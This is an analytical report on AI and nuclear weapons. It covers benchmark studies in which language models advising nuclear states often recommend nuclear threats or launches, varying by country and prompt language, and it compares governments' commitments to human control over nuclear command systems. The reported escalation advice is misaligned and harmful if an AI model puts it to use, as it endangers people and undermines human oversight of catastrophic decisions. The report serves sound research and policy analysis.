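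Jensen and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the country and kept the scenario the same. Across all models, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons was highest for North Korea, at 31 per cent, followed by Pakistan at 20 and Russia and France at 17. It was 14 per cent for Britain, 12 for China, 11 for India and Israel, and just under 10 for the United States. GLM chose a nuclear option in 16 per cent of answers when advising India and 35 per cent when advising Pakistan. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use pledge.

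These models evidently adjust their answers to their training text about each state, rather than giving every government the American answer. Their answers for Pakistan, for example, could reflect its doctrine accurately or repeat foreign stereotypes of it. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias for that reason. North Korea's figure fits a state whose law allows pre-emptive nuclear use, but most of the training text about North Korea was written by its opponents.

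The country where a model is trained is a poor guide to how readily it escalates. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, reports that Chinese models escalate in a systematically different way from Western ones, especially when they play the United States. But in the nuclear benchmark, the two models most inclined to nuclear threats and the one least inclined are all Chinese. An older test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that advice on using force varied by model and by the country being advised.

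Language may matter as much as nationality. Touchent gave nine models the same scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times each. Each model advised a fictional state that had just armed its nuclear weapons and was losing, tying or winning a contest over a resource. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a launch.

| Model and position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
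|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93 | 17 | 90 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

Japanese prompts made the Claude models and Gemini Pro more restrained, but French and Portuguese prompts made Gemini Pro launch every time. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese, its launch rate when winning fell from 93 to 37 per cent. The baseline in this test was 93 per cent rather than 40 because telling the model to reason in writing, even in English, made launches much more common. Touchent thinks Japanese texts about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may explain the restraint, though the models almost never mentioned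 either city. One of the Claude models also translated the prompts, which might account for part of the effect in Claude but not in Gemini.

Evidence from outside nuclear scenarios conflicts on whether a model's answers depend on the language of the question. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) put 20 statements about the war in Ukraine to three current models in 112 languages, and the balance between pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian answers changed with the language. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) translated its questions about disputes between countries into Russian, French and Chinese and found only marginal differences. The two studies used different models and questions, so both results may be right.

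None of these studies tests a nuclear crisis in the languages and roles of two actual rivals. Jensen and colleagues tested all nine nuclear powers, but only in English. Touchent tested four languages, but not Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Urdu, Korean or Hebrew. His scenario used invented states and a victim that could not hit back, so there was no mutual vulnerability. The English results may be realistic for India and Pakistan, whose officers do much of their staff work in English, but they are a poor guide to the advice a Russian or Chinese general would get from AI.

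The studies also mostly ask a model what to do, while a crisis adviser would more often have to predict what the other side is about to do. Payne also collected forecasts, and the models were fairly accurate, but when a rival changed its behaviour under a deadline, they predicted restraint just before a nuclear strike. That kind of error makes leaders too calm. In Korea, predicting an attack that isn't coming would be worse, and nobody has measured how often a model would do so when advising either Seoul or Pyongyang.

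A government that consults a model anyway could ask the same question many times, in several languages and from the rival's position as well as its own. If the answers differed widely, officials would know that the model's advice is unstable, which they could not tell from a single confident answer. These checks take minutes, so a government facing a missile from a neighbour would have to do them before the crisis.

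## Human control over nuclear weapons: one phrase, different commitments

Five of the nine nuclear powers have said publicly that humans will control or decide on the use of their nuclear weapons, but they have not all promised the same thing. The narrowest promise leaves room for AI almost everywhere except at the moment of decision. If a president ordered a nuclear strike because a language model recommended it, he would still have made the decision himself, and his government could truthfully say that a human was in control.

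### Who must act, when, and over which weapons

In France, Russia and the United States, the president is the human who can order a nuclear strike. But "a human in the loop", the usual American phrase, could also describe a junior officer who forwards all of the software's output. Human control depends on whether the human involved has the time, information and authority to reject that output. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had enough of all three to dismiss a false satellite warning.

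A human can also make the decision long in advance. If North Korea's automatic strike rests on a recorded order, Kim Jong Un has already made the decision, for a situation he could only guess at. Whether this counts as human control depends on whether someone has to decide at the time of the strike, and none of the official promises specifies that.

Commitments to human control differ most in the stage at which a person must act. Suppose satellites report an attack but a radar shows nothing. Software at the warning centre treats the radar as faulty and leaves its report out. A second program ranks three possible responses, the president picks one within four minutes, and a third program sends the coded order to the missile crews. The president made the decision, but without the one report that might have changed his mind. A government that promises only that a human will decide could still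 replace officers like Petrov, who judge whether a warning is real, with a program.

Promises also differ in the weapons they cover. Saalman points out that the United States requires "human control" in nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons, which complicates the rules for aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. A promise about nuclear use also does not apply to a conventional drone that picks out and destroys a rival's nuclear launcher, although such an attack could start a nuclear war.

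The table compares the main official wordings. "If critical" means that the promise covers only those actions that the government itself considers critical.

| Wording | Warning and advice | Decision | Passing on the order | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | If critical | Yes, including the decision to stop | If critical | Nuclear |
| China and United States, 2024 | No | Yes | No | Nuclear |
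| Britain, France and United States, 2025 | If critical | Yes | If critical | Nuclear |
| India, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Nuclear |
| China, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | "Relevant weapon systems" |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nuclear |

### What the nine governments have said

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The promise covers more than the decision itself, because a warning officer helps to inform it and a missile crew executes it. But the administration did not list the critical actions, so a program that discards faulty sensor readings might count as critical or as routine maintenance.

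The Trump administration has published no review of its own, but it has repeated the promise. On 31 October 2025, France spoke at the UN for itself, Britain and the United States. Its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) reaffirmed what the three governments called a long-standing commitment to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Involvement" is weaker than "control", since an officer who merely watches a screen is involved but not in control.

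China's wording has changed twice. According to Saalman, it called at the UN in 2021 for human control of "relevant weapon systems". On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In its arms control white paper of November 2025, China went back to "relevant weapon systems". This phrase is broader than the 2024 wording because it could cover drones and conventional missiles. However, China decides which systems are relevant and does not name nuclear ones. Saalman reads the change as a sign that Chinese policy is ambiguous and may shift.

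A milder explanation is that officials may have reused their standard phrase from talks on autonomous weapons, since the white paper deals with every kind of arms control. A white paper also does not cancel a statement by two presidents. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. That statement was also about weapons in general.

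At the UN on 3 November 2025, India's delegate gave the country's position in one sentence, saying that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The statement fits India's 2003 doctrine but leaves out warning, advice and the transmission of orders.

India has also not endorsed the main international texts on military AI, which come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Saalman counts 58 signatories to the 2023 summit's call to action and 63 countries behind the 2024 summit's "Blueprint for Action", and neither India nor China is among them. The 2024 text includes nearly the same nuclear formula that Washington, London and Paris use, so a government that endorses it accepts human control at more stages than India has promised. India's reluctance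 may have more to do with the forum than with the principle of human control, since it argued in UN talks in 2025 that human judgement over autonomous weapons was essential.

Russia made no promise of its own when the UN discussed the subject. Its 2024 nuclear policy gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not limit what machines may do before or after he makes it. Pakistan's diplomats have warned that AI in nuclear systems could cause miscalculation, but that warning is not a promise about Pakistan's own systems. North Korea has only its 2022 law, which contains the automatic clause. Israel has not publicly promised human control over its nuclear weapons, and could hardly do so without acknowledging them.

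### Resolution 80/23

In 2025 Mexico brought the question to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved Mexico's draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December, with no nuclear power voting in favour. The vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

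The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, but it is not legally binding. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming this, and confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

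The Assembly's stated concerns include hallucinations (confident false outputs), automation bias and shorter times for action, all of which can affect a human's decision. It therefore asked for oversight of the whole command system, whereas the Biden-Xi statement covers only the final decision.

India and Russia explained their votes in the committee, and France did so for itself, Britain and the United States. The table relies on *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, for China and Pakistan.

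| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | Too little on the potential benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Premature; no agreed meaning of "artificial intelligence" or "human control"; a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states, as part of strategic stability |
| Israel | Against | None in its statements of 30 October and 3 November, which dealt with other drafts |
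| North Korea | Against | None in its statement of 30 October, which dealt with other drafts |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons, according to Mennesson and Harjani |
| India | Abstained | No common understanding of the concepts; AI could improve NC3; states should not stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Leaves out risks beyond NC3, and differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose |

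The reason Britain, France and the United States gave is weak. The Assembly did mention benefits, though only for verifying disarmament. Australia, an American ally, also wanted the text to say more about opportunities but voted in favour, while Japan abstained on similar grounds. Mennesson and Harjani infer, plausibly, that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The three governments had already promised human control over "critical" actions. A vote for the resolution would have extended that promise to their entire command systems and invited other states to ask for the published rules.

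Russia had the better argument. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that without agreed terms any commitments would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, similarly complained that the text does not address what human control requires in the nuclear field specifically. But governments usually settle definitions by negotiating, and the resolution called for them to do that. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to talk first, in a discussion that also covered the rest of strategic stability. Russia includes so much under that heading that the discussion could take a very long time to reach AI.

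On the same day, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against that one too. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so their difficulty was with the nuclear text, not with UN discussion of military AI. The Trump administration had a wider objection, fearing that the general resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

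The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obvious place to take up the Assembly's request, because the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all belong to the treaty. But any wording on AI agreed there could cover only those five nuclear powers, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Assembly's main advantage as a forum is that it includes all nine. However, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

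### November 2026: the declaration and the understanding

When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they issued a joint declaration on UN reform, energy supplies, respect for state consent and the immunity of officials, and nuclear risks. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date for it. Gulf News' *No winners in nuclear war* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the full declaration, which the Greek news site Newsbomb printed, does not mention AI.

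The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a separate understanding between Trump and Xi. He told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred name for AI.) He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

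Bessent's formulation is wider than the one Biden and Xi used because it also covers conventional weapons. If both governments applied it, it might cover attacks that nuclear promises leave out, such as a large conventional attack on launchers or command posts. It is also weaker, because "involved" requires less than "control" and nobody has defined a major operation. A single drone destroying a nuclear launcher would probably not count as one. Bessent's own sentences differ on whether the rule applies to all military decisions or only to major ones.

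Bessent's words are an American official's summary of a private conversation. The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters report, quotes no Chinese official confirming it. Bessent also did not say that the two leaders had put the understanding in writing, so it is much less firm than the three-way declaration. It is still politically significant that a Trump official presented human involvement as a major achievement, a year after the administration voted against the UN resolution.

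At the summit, Xi proposed mechanisms for communication and crisis management, but the three leaders did not establish any in their declaration, according to an analysis in Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine. In the analysis, the most important result was China's willingness to discuss nuclear risks with both Washington and Moscow, because Beijing had long refused three-way talks.

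### Red lines, definitions and a hotline

Two scholars had published more detailed proposals in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held since 2019.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by a hacker, and the victim might have only minutes to judge whether the attack was deliberate. Sisson's rule would limit what a state does to its rival's nuclear systems, whereas the official promises cover only the state's own.

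Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that both countries forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

Jiang also suggests a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to say that a strange operation by its software was an accident, or that it was still investigating, before the other treated the operation as an attack. The best objection is that Chinese officials might not answer in time, since an automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, they refused to answer American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins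 University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and the two are organised differently for such talks. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, while several American agencies split responsibility for it.

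### A useful start or a hidden disagreement?

One argument for a vague common phrase is that a precise one might not have been achievable. China has refused most nuclear arms control talks, but in 2024 it agreed with the United States on a sentence about nuclear weapons and AI. If Biden had insisted on defining "control" first, he might have got no agreement. At home, officials can also cite a presidential promise against a colleague who wants to automate retaliation, which two American writers proposed in 2019. Mennesson and Harjani make a similar case for the UN resolution. They accept that it leaves "control" and "oversight" undefined, but think it gives governments a place to work out the definitions.

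The argument against the phrase is that it lets governments agree without changing anything. Leaders rarely want to hand their most important power to a machine, so they give up almost nothing by promising to keep the decision. Armed forces are most likely to use AI for warning and advice, which the Biden-Xi statement leaves out. Misunderstanding the phrase could also be dangerous. If American officials assume that a Chinese officer checks every alert against the original sensor data when a program actually does it, they may underestimate how quickly a technical fault could lead to a Chinese alert.

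On balance, the 2024 phrase was a useful first step because it rules out the worst arrangement, in which no human decides. It is weak evidence that AI will stay out of the rest of the process, and repeating it at further summits would add little. Governments would gain more from saying which stages they mean. Without revealing any code, the United States could explain which actions it considers critical, and China could say whether "relevant weapon systems" include nuclear ones.

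Human control is harder to verify. Inspectors could not confirm it by examining software, even if a government let them in, because an engineer could change the program after they left. Outsiders can check mostly physical or procedural measures.

- **Published policy.** Anyone can see whether a state has published the rules that the UN resolution asks for, though not whether it follows them. Detailed rules are still better than vague ones, since a leak or an accident could show that a government had broken them. A promise that AI will process data from only one of two independent warning systems, for example, is specific enough for someone to catch a breach.
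- **Stored warheads.** While a state keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, people have to fetch and fit them, so no program can launch them alone. Rivals can partly observe this by watching depots. China, India and Pakistan store most or all of their warheads this way, which is better evidence of human control over launch than anything they have said. It tells outsiders nothing about warning or advice, and it will count for less if China puts more warheads on its missiles in order to launch on warning.
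- **Exercises.** A government could invite foreign officers to watch crews practise with the software switched off. The hosts could stage the event, but they would at least have to show that their people know how to work without the machine.
- **Hotlines.** The Responsible Statecraft analysis recommends regular tests of emergency channels. Either side can make a test call without warning, at night or on a public holiday, and record how long it takes for someone with the authority to speak to answer.

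## Frameworks for comparing AI and nuclear policy across regions

The same use of AI can be harmless between two nuclear powers and dangerous between another two, so researchers have tried to compare countries and regions by asking the same questions about each. Some frameworks compare regions, some compare weapons and software, and others compare nuclear postures or what each government means by stability. Two of the most useful have little to do with AI, but they explain differences between states that the newer ones miss.

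### Comparing regions

From 2018 to 2020 SIPRI studied how machine learning and autonomous machines might affect nuclear risk in different parts of the world. It held workshops in Sweden on Europe and North America, in China on East Asia and in Sri Lanka on South Asia, then brought the regions together in New York. Participants and authors came from 19 countries and territories. SIPRI published a volume of essays on each region and then a final report by Boulanin and colleagues, who expected AI to affect stability differently from one region to another. They named the factors that they thought would matter:

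- the size and sophistication of each state's nuclear and conventional arsenals
- how quickly it adopts new technology
- geography and political tensions
- whether rivals are technologically equal
- how mature the strategic relationship between them is

The project used the narrow definition of strategic stability for every region, and looked for signs of AI in the nuclear forces of the eight states that admit to having them. It left out Israel, although people from Israel took part.

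Their main finding is that if a dominant state uses AI to improve its nuclear forces, a weaker rival may lose confidence that it could retaliate, but if the weaker state does so, the two may move closer to mutual vulnerability. Between rivals with similar forces, AI might be stabilising, because leaders on both sides would feel better prepared for a crisis.

Alert levels may matter more to stability than equal forces do, though equality is a reasonable first guess. Russia and the United States have roughly equal forces but little time to catch a mistaken report, while China and India have unequal forces and more time.

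Boulanin and colleagues also argued that AI could damage stability before anyone deploys it, since a government may react to what it believes a rival is developing. The government might join an AI race, build more nuclear weapons, drop a restraint such as no first use, raise its alert level or automate its launch procedures. Six years later, states have done some of these things, but it is hard to show that AI was the reason. Hui Zhang, for example, traces China's build-up to fears of American missile defences and counterforce weapons.

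The project was more useful for suggesting what to look for than for testing its hypothesis. The list does not show which factors matter most. Any two regions differ in some way, so it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the hypothesis. Much of the evidence about effects came from expert discussion because there were few systems to study.

The project's account of AI is now out of date. Boulanin and colleagues described narrow programs that work reliably only in the tasks and settings their engineers planned for. They thought the latest advances of the time would not become real military capabilities "for many years, if not decades". Five years later Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases, and armed forces now experiment with language models that answer questions on almost any subject.

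### Comparing weapons and software

Saalman, who worked on the 2020 report, published a narrower survey in February 2026. It compares the nuclear postures of China, India and the United States, the norms (shared rules of conduct) they support, and their weapons and other systems that may already use AI.

Their official policies are hard to compare because the American government has published far more than the others about its nuclear command system and what AI might do in it. China is a distant second, and Indian officials avoid the subject, although all three governments publish freely about AI, including military AI. Saalman therefore used technical journals, news reports and company announcements, which she thinks provide "greater symmetric transparency". She suggests the three governments could base future talks on what AI does in particular systems, such as planning maintenance or analysing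 sensor data.

That is practical, because an official who refuses to discuss launch procedures might be willing to discuss how engineers test maintenance software. But unofficial sources allow a fairer comparison only up to a point, because the kinds of sources differ between countries. Saalman's Chinese evidence includes contracts that the armed forces awarded in 2020 for satellite image analysis and drone swarms. Her Indian evidence includes a laboratory director's statement that AI is streamlining missile production. Much of the American evidence comes from the national laboratories, the Air Force and its suppliers. A contract shows that an army agreed to pay for something, while a supplier's announcement may describe what it hopes to deliver.

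Her certainty also varies. In the body of the survey, she writes that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the DF-26's ability to hit moving ships, and that China's H-6N bomber "may" have some AI. The summary lists both among the systems into which China has integrated AI functions. She thinks India's Mirage aircraft may have some AI because France has added it to its own Mirages. She found no explicit mention of AI for the Trident and Minuteman missiles, which carry most of America's deployed warheads. The survey does not confirm that any of the three countries uses AI to judge whether an attack is under way or to recommend a nuclear response.

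Mistakes matter most for India because the list of its nuclear-related systems with AI is short. One of the few entries, the image-processing software on the Rafale, is probably wrong. Saalman's account of Indian officials' reluctance to discuss the subject rests partly on interviews from 2018. She also leaves out India's 2025 assurance to the UN about human decisions.

Unofficial sources cover the countries more evenly than government policy does, since an analyst can find at least some information about each one. But this information is what people have reported, and the analyst has to check each report separately.

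### Comparing risks among three great powers

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), deals with the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. It sorts the risks into those in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), those that change the balance of nuclear forces, and those that arise when AI-enabled conventional systems become entangled with nuclear ones. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, wrote the report with three others.

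They then name three factors that make a particular use of AI more or less dangerous: the role of people, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown would disable or mislead the whole system.

This is the best framework for judging an individual program, because engineers can change the role of people and reduce single points of failure. For example, a program that predicts when a radar will need repair is fairly harmless if a technician reads the prediction, but much more dangerous if it can switch off a radar it classifies as faulty. The balance between attackers and defenders is harder to judge, because it depends on how well secret systems perform and on what the other side builds in response.

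CNAS also recommends that Washington develop criteria for how and when to keep people in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. This would go further than the official American promise, which covers only "critical" actions.

The framework was designed for three countries, and its recommendations address American policymakers. Analysts could ask the same questions about Pakistan or North Korea, but they would rarely know enough about either country's systems to answer them. The three factors also leave out what a state plans to do with its nuclear weapons, which affects how much harm a faulty program could cause.

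### Comparing nuclear postures

Vipin Narang, an American political scientist, studied those plans in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), which is not about AI. He examined states with smaller arsenals than the superpowers: France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa, which gave up its weapons around 1990. He sorted their postures into three types:

- A state with a catalytic posture hints that it might reveal or use a nuclear weapon, so that a powerful friend, usually the United States, steps in to end the crisis. Pakistan did this until the late 1990s.
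- A state with an assured retaliation posture keeps its weapons safe and plans to use them after a nuclear attack. China and India are the main examples.
- A state with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack. France took this approach in the Cold War, and Pakistan has done so since 1998.

In Narang's theory, a state with a reliable protector can choose the catalytic posture. A state without one tends towards asymmetric escalation if a neighbouring enemy has stronger conventional forces. Without such an enemy, its choice depends on how far its leaders trust the armed forces with nuclear weapons and on how much it can afford.

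Vipin Narang concluded from past disputes that only asymmetric escalation reliably deterred conventional attacks, but that this posture made nuclear weapons harder to control because they have to be ready for early use. India's air strikes on Pakistan in 2019 and 2025 weaken the claim about deterrence, although India did not send in its army.

Nuclear posture is useful for comparing states' AI policies because it helps explain what a state would want an AI program to do. However, Narang's typology of postures leaves out the United States and Russia, and states with the same type of posture can still differ widely. Narang put China and India in one category, but only China appears to be building a launch-on-warning capability.

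### Comparing ideas of stability

Boulanin and colleagues apply one definition of stability everywhere. In *The End of Strategic Stability?*, Rubin and Stulberg (2018) question whether other governments understand the concept as Americans do. They point out that even the Cold War superpowers understood it quite differently, though many people believed they shared a conception of it. A reviewer in an American military journal (*Book Review*, 2018) adds that today's rivals still find stability hard to define or negotiate.

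*The End of Strategic Stability?* (Georgetown University Press) brings together 17 regional experts on current and potential nuclear powers. The publisher's page lists eight states, including Iran and Saudi Arabia, which have no nuclear weapons. Covering potential powers is an advantage in the Middle East, where the main nuclear question is whether a second state will get the bomb. Some chapters discuss new technology, such as Chinese views of hypersonic missiles, but the book appeared before most research on AI and nuclear risk.

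Comparing ideas cannshow how much they affect behaviour. A government could define stability broadly and still build the forces that an analyst with a narrow definition would recommend. Most countries also get only one or two chapters, so some of the differences may be between the experts rather than the states.

### One warning program in three countries

Suppose the United States, China and Pakistan each install the same AI program in their warning centres. Each country's copy combines data from all its sensors and estimates the chance that an attack is under way. It works faster than officers can and makes fewer mistakes than any single sensor. None of the researchers discussed this exact case, so the table applies their reasoning to it.

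| Framework | United States | China | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues | Helps with Russia, but may worry China | Helps, because China is weaker than the United States | Helps the weaker side, but leaves little time to act |
| Saalman | Easiest to document | Harder to document; promise covers only the final decision | Not covered |
| CNAS | Low risk if officers still compare independent sensors | Higher risk if leaders rely on the program alone | Not covered; probably high risk, with few sensors to check it |
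| Narang | Not covered | Little need for speed, so adoption may signal a change of posture | Dangerous if it prompts early deployment |
| Rubin and Stulberg | Good if it reduces reasons to strike first | Also depends on American defences and restraint | Also depends on India's conventional strength |

The frameworks' conclusions differ most for China. By Boulanin and colleagues' reasoning, better warning would make China more confident that it could retaliate and less likely to panic. Narang's typology suggests a more worrying interpretation. A state that plans to retaliate after an attack gains little from a program that saves it two minutes, so China's interest in one might mean it intends to launch on warning. Outsiders can partly test these interpretations by watching whether China keeps its warheads in storage. As long as it does, the more favourable interpretation is plausible.

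For the United States, the main question is whether officers still have independent reports to compare, as CNAS's point about single failures implies. Suppose satellites and radars each report a false attack on one day in 1,000, independently of each other. Both would do so on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly once in 2,700 years. Now suppose the program replaces that comparison and reports a false attack on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. It makes ten times fewer false reports than either sensor, but a hundred times more than the two sensors together. (These rates are invented.)

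Officers could instead keep the sensors separate and use the program as a third check. Requiring all three to agree would make false alarms even rarer, but officers would miss more real attacks. If each source independently detects 95 per cent of attacks, two sources both detect about 90 per cent and all three about 86 per cent. Boulanin and colleagues recommend using more than one type of sensor with different pattern-recognition algorithms, and having trained people verify the results. This would keep one faulty program from misreading every source in the same way.

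Pakistan might use the program differently. Warning of an Indian missile would come too late to be much use, so Pakistani commanders would probably most want early warning of Indian tanks and aircraft. A false report of an Indian mobilisation could lead them to move Nasr missiles forward. Testing the program on missile launches would not show how well it recognises a mobilisation.

Analysts who agreed about all these effects might still disagree about whether to call them stabilising. An American program that reduced false alarms would improve crisis stability in the narrow sense, but Chinese officials could object that better warning made Washington feel safer behind its missile defences and therefore freer to put pressure on China.

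For this case, Narang's typology is the best guide to what the program would do, and CNAS's factors are the best guide to how it could fail. Saalman's survey addresses the prior question of how much evidence there is that such a program exists.

### Weaknesses that the frameworks share

All five frameworks leave out at least one nuclear power.

| Framework | What it compares | Nuclear powers it leaves out |
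|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues | Regions | Israel |
| Saalman | Postures, norms and systems | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia |
| CNAS | Uses of AI in a three-way rivalry | Britain, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Narang | Postures of smaller nuclear powers | Britain, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Rubin and Stulberg | Ideas of stability | Britain, France, North Korea |

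Only China appears in all five, and Britain and North Korea appear only in the 2020 SIPRI report. Researchers have therefore done little to compare Korea with other regions, even though both sides there have strong reasons to fire first.

Governments also differ greatly in how much they publish, which can distort a count of AI systems. Suppose two states each have 20 uses of AI in their nuclear forces. If one publishes half of them and the other 15 per cent, a careful researcher will find ten in the first state and three in the second, and may conclude that the first is far ahead. India's short list in Saalman's survey could mean that India uses little AI or that it publishes little about it. The United States is also becoming less open, since the Pentagon does not plan to publish its current nuclear review.

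English-language research has a related problem, though the extent varies by study. Saalman and the 2020 SIPRI team used Chinese sources, and the SIPRI team also used Korean and Russian ones. But Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on AI and nuclear weapons draws on Western writing, especially American. A Chinese article warning that American AI could find mobile missiles may therefore repeat an American claim. The article is still good evidence of Chinese fears, but Western researchers who cite it as evidence that the threat is real may be using an American claim to support itself.

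Reported systems can be hard to distinguish from systems in service, even in careful work. In its table on North Korea, the 2020 SIPRI report lists AI as in use for reconnaissance and surveillance but gives the status as research and development. The entry is based on North Korean research on mobile robots that measure distances and recognise obstacles, which SIPRI thought might be applied to drones. An article about a robot, a signed contract, a successful test and a system in daily use are all evidence of interest in AI, but only a system in use could currently mislead an officer.

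### What a sound comparison would hold constant

To find out whether geography or posture changes what AI does, a researcher has to keep other things the same. At a minimum, these are:

- The task. A program that detects missile launches should not be compared with one that plans repairs.
- The stage of use. Systems in service belong together, and so do research projects.
- The role of people. In every country, the program should either inform an officer or act by itself.
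- The definition of stability. A researcher who uses the narrow sense for one rivalry and a wider one for another will find differences that come only from the definitions.
- The date and type of evidence. A 2020 contract in China is a poor match for a 2026 statement by an American general.

Nobody can hold all of this constant with the public evidence available, but states that face more than one rival allow a more controlled comparison. India plans for both China and Pakistan with the same officers, laboratories and no-first-use doctrine. If an Indian program that tracks launchers alarmed Pakistan much more than China, differences in software or Indian doctrine could not explain it. Distance, the size of the rival's arsenal and the history between the countries would be better explanations. The United States offers a similar comparison between Russia and China, although its missile defences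 and war plans differ between the two.

A researcher can also compare one state before and after a change, as Narang did with Pakistan's posture in the 1990s. If China begins to keep many more warheads on its missiles, analysts could compare the effects of the same warning software before and after that change. They would need to start collecting evidence now and to allow for other changes in the same years, including improvements in the software and in American missile defences.
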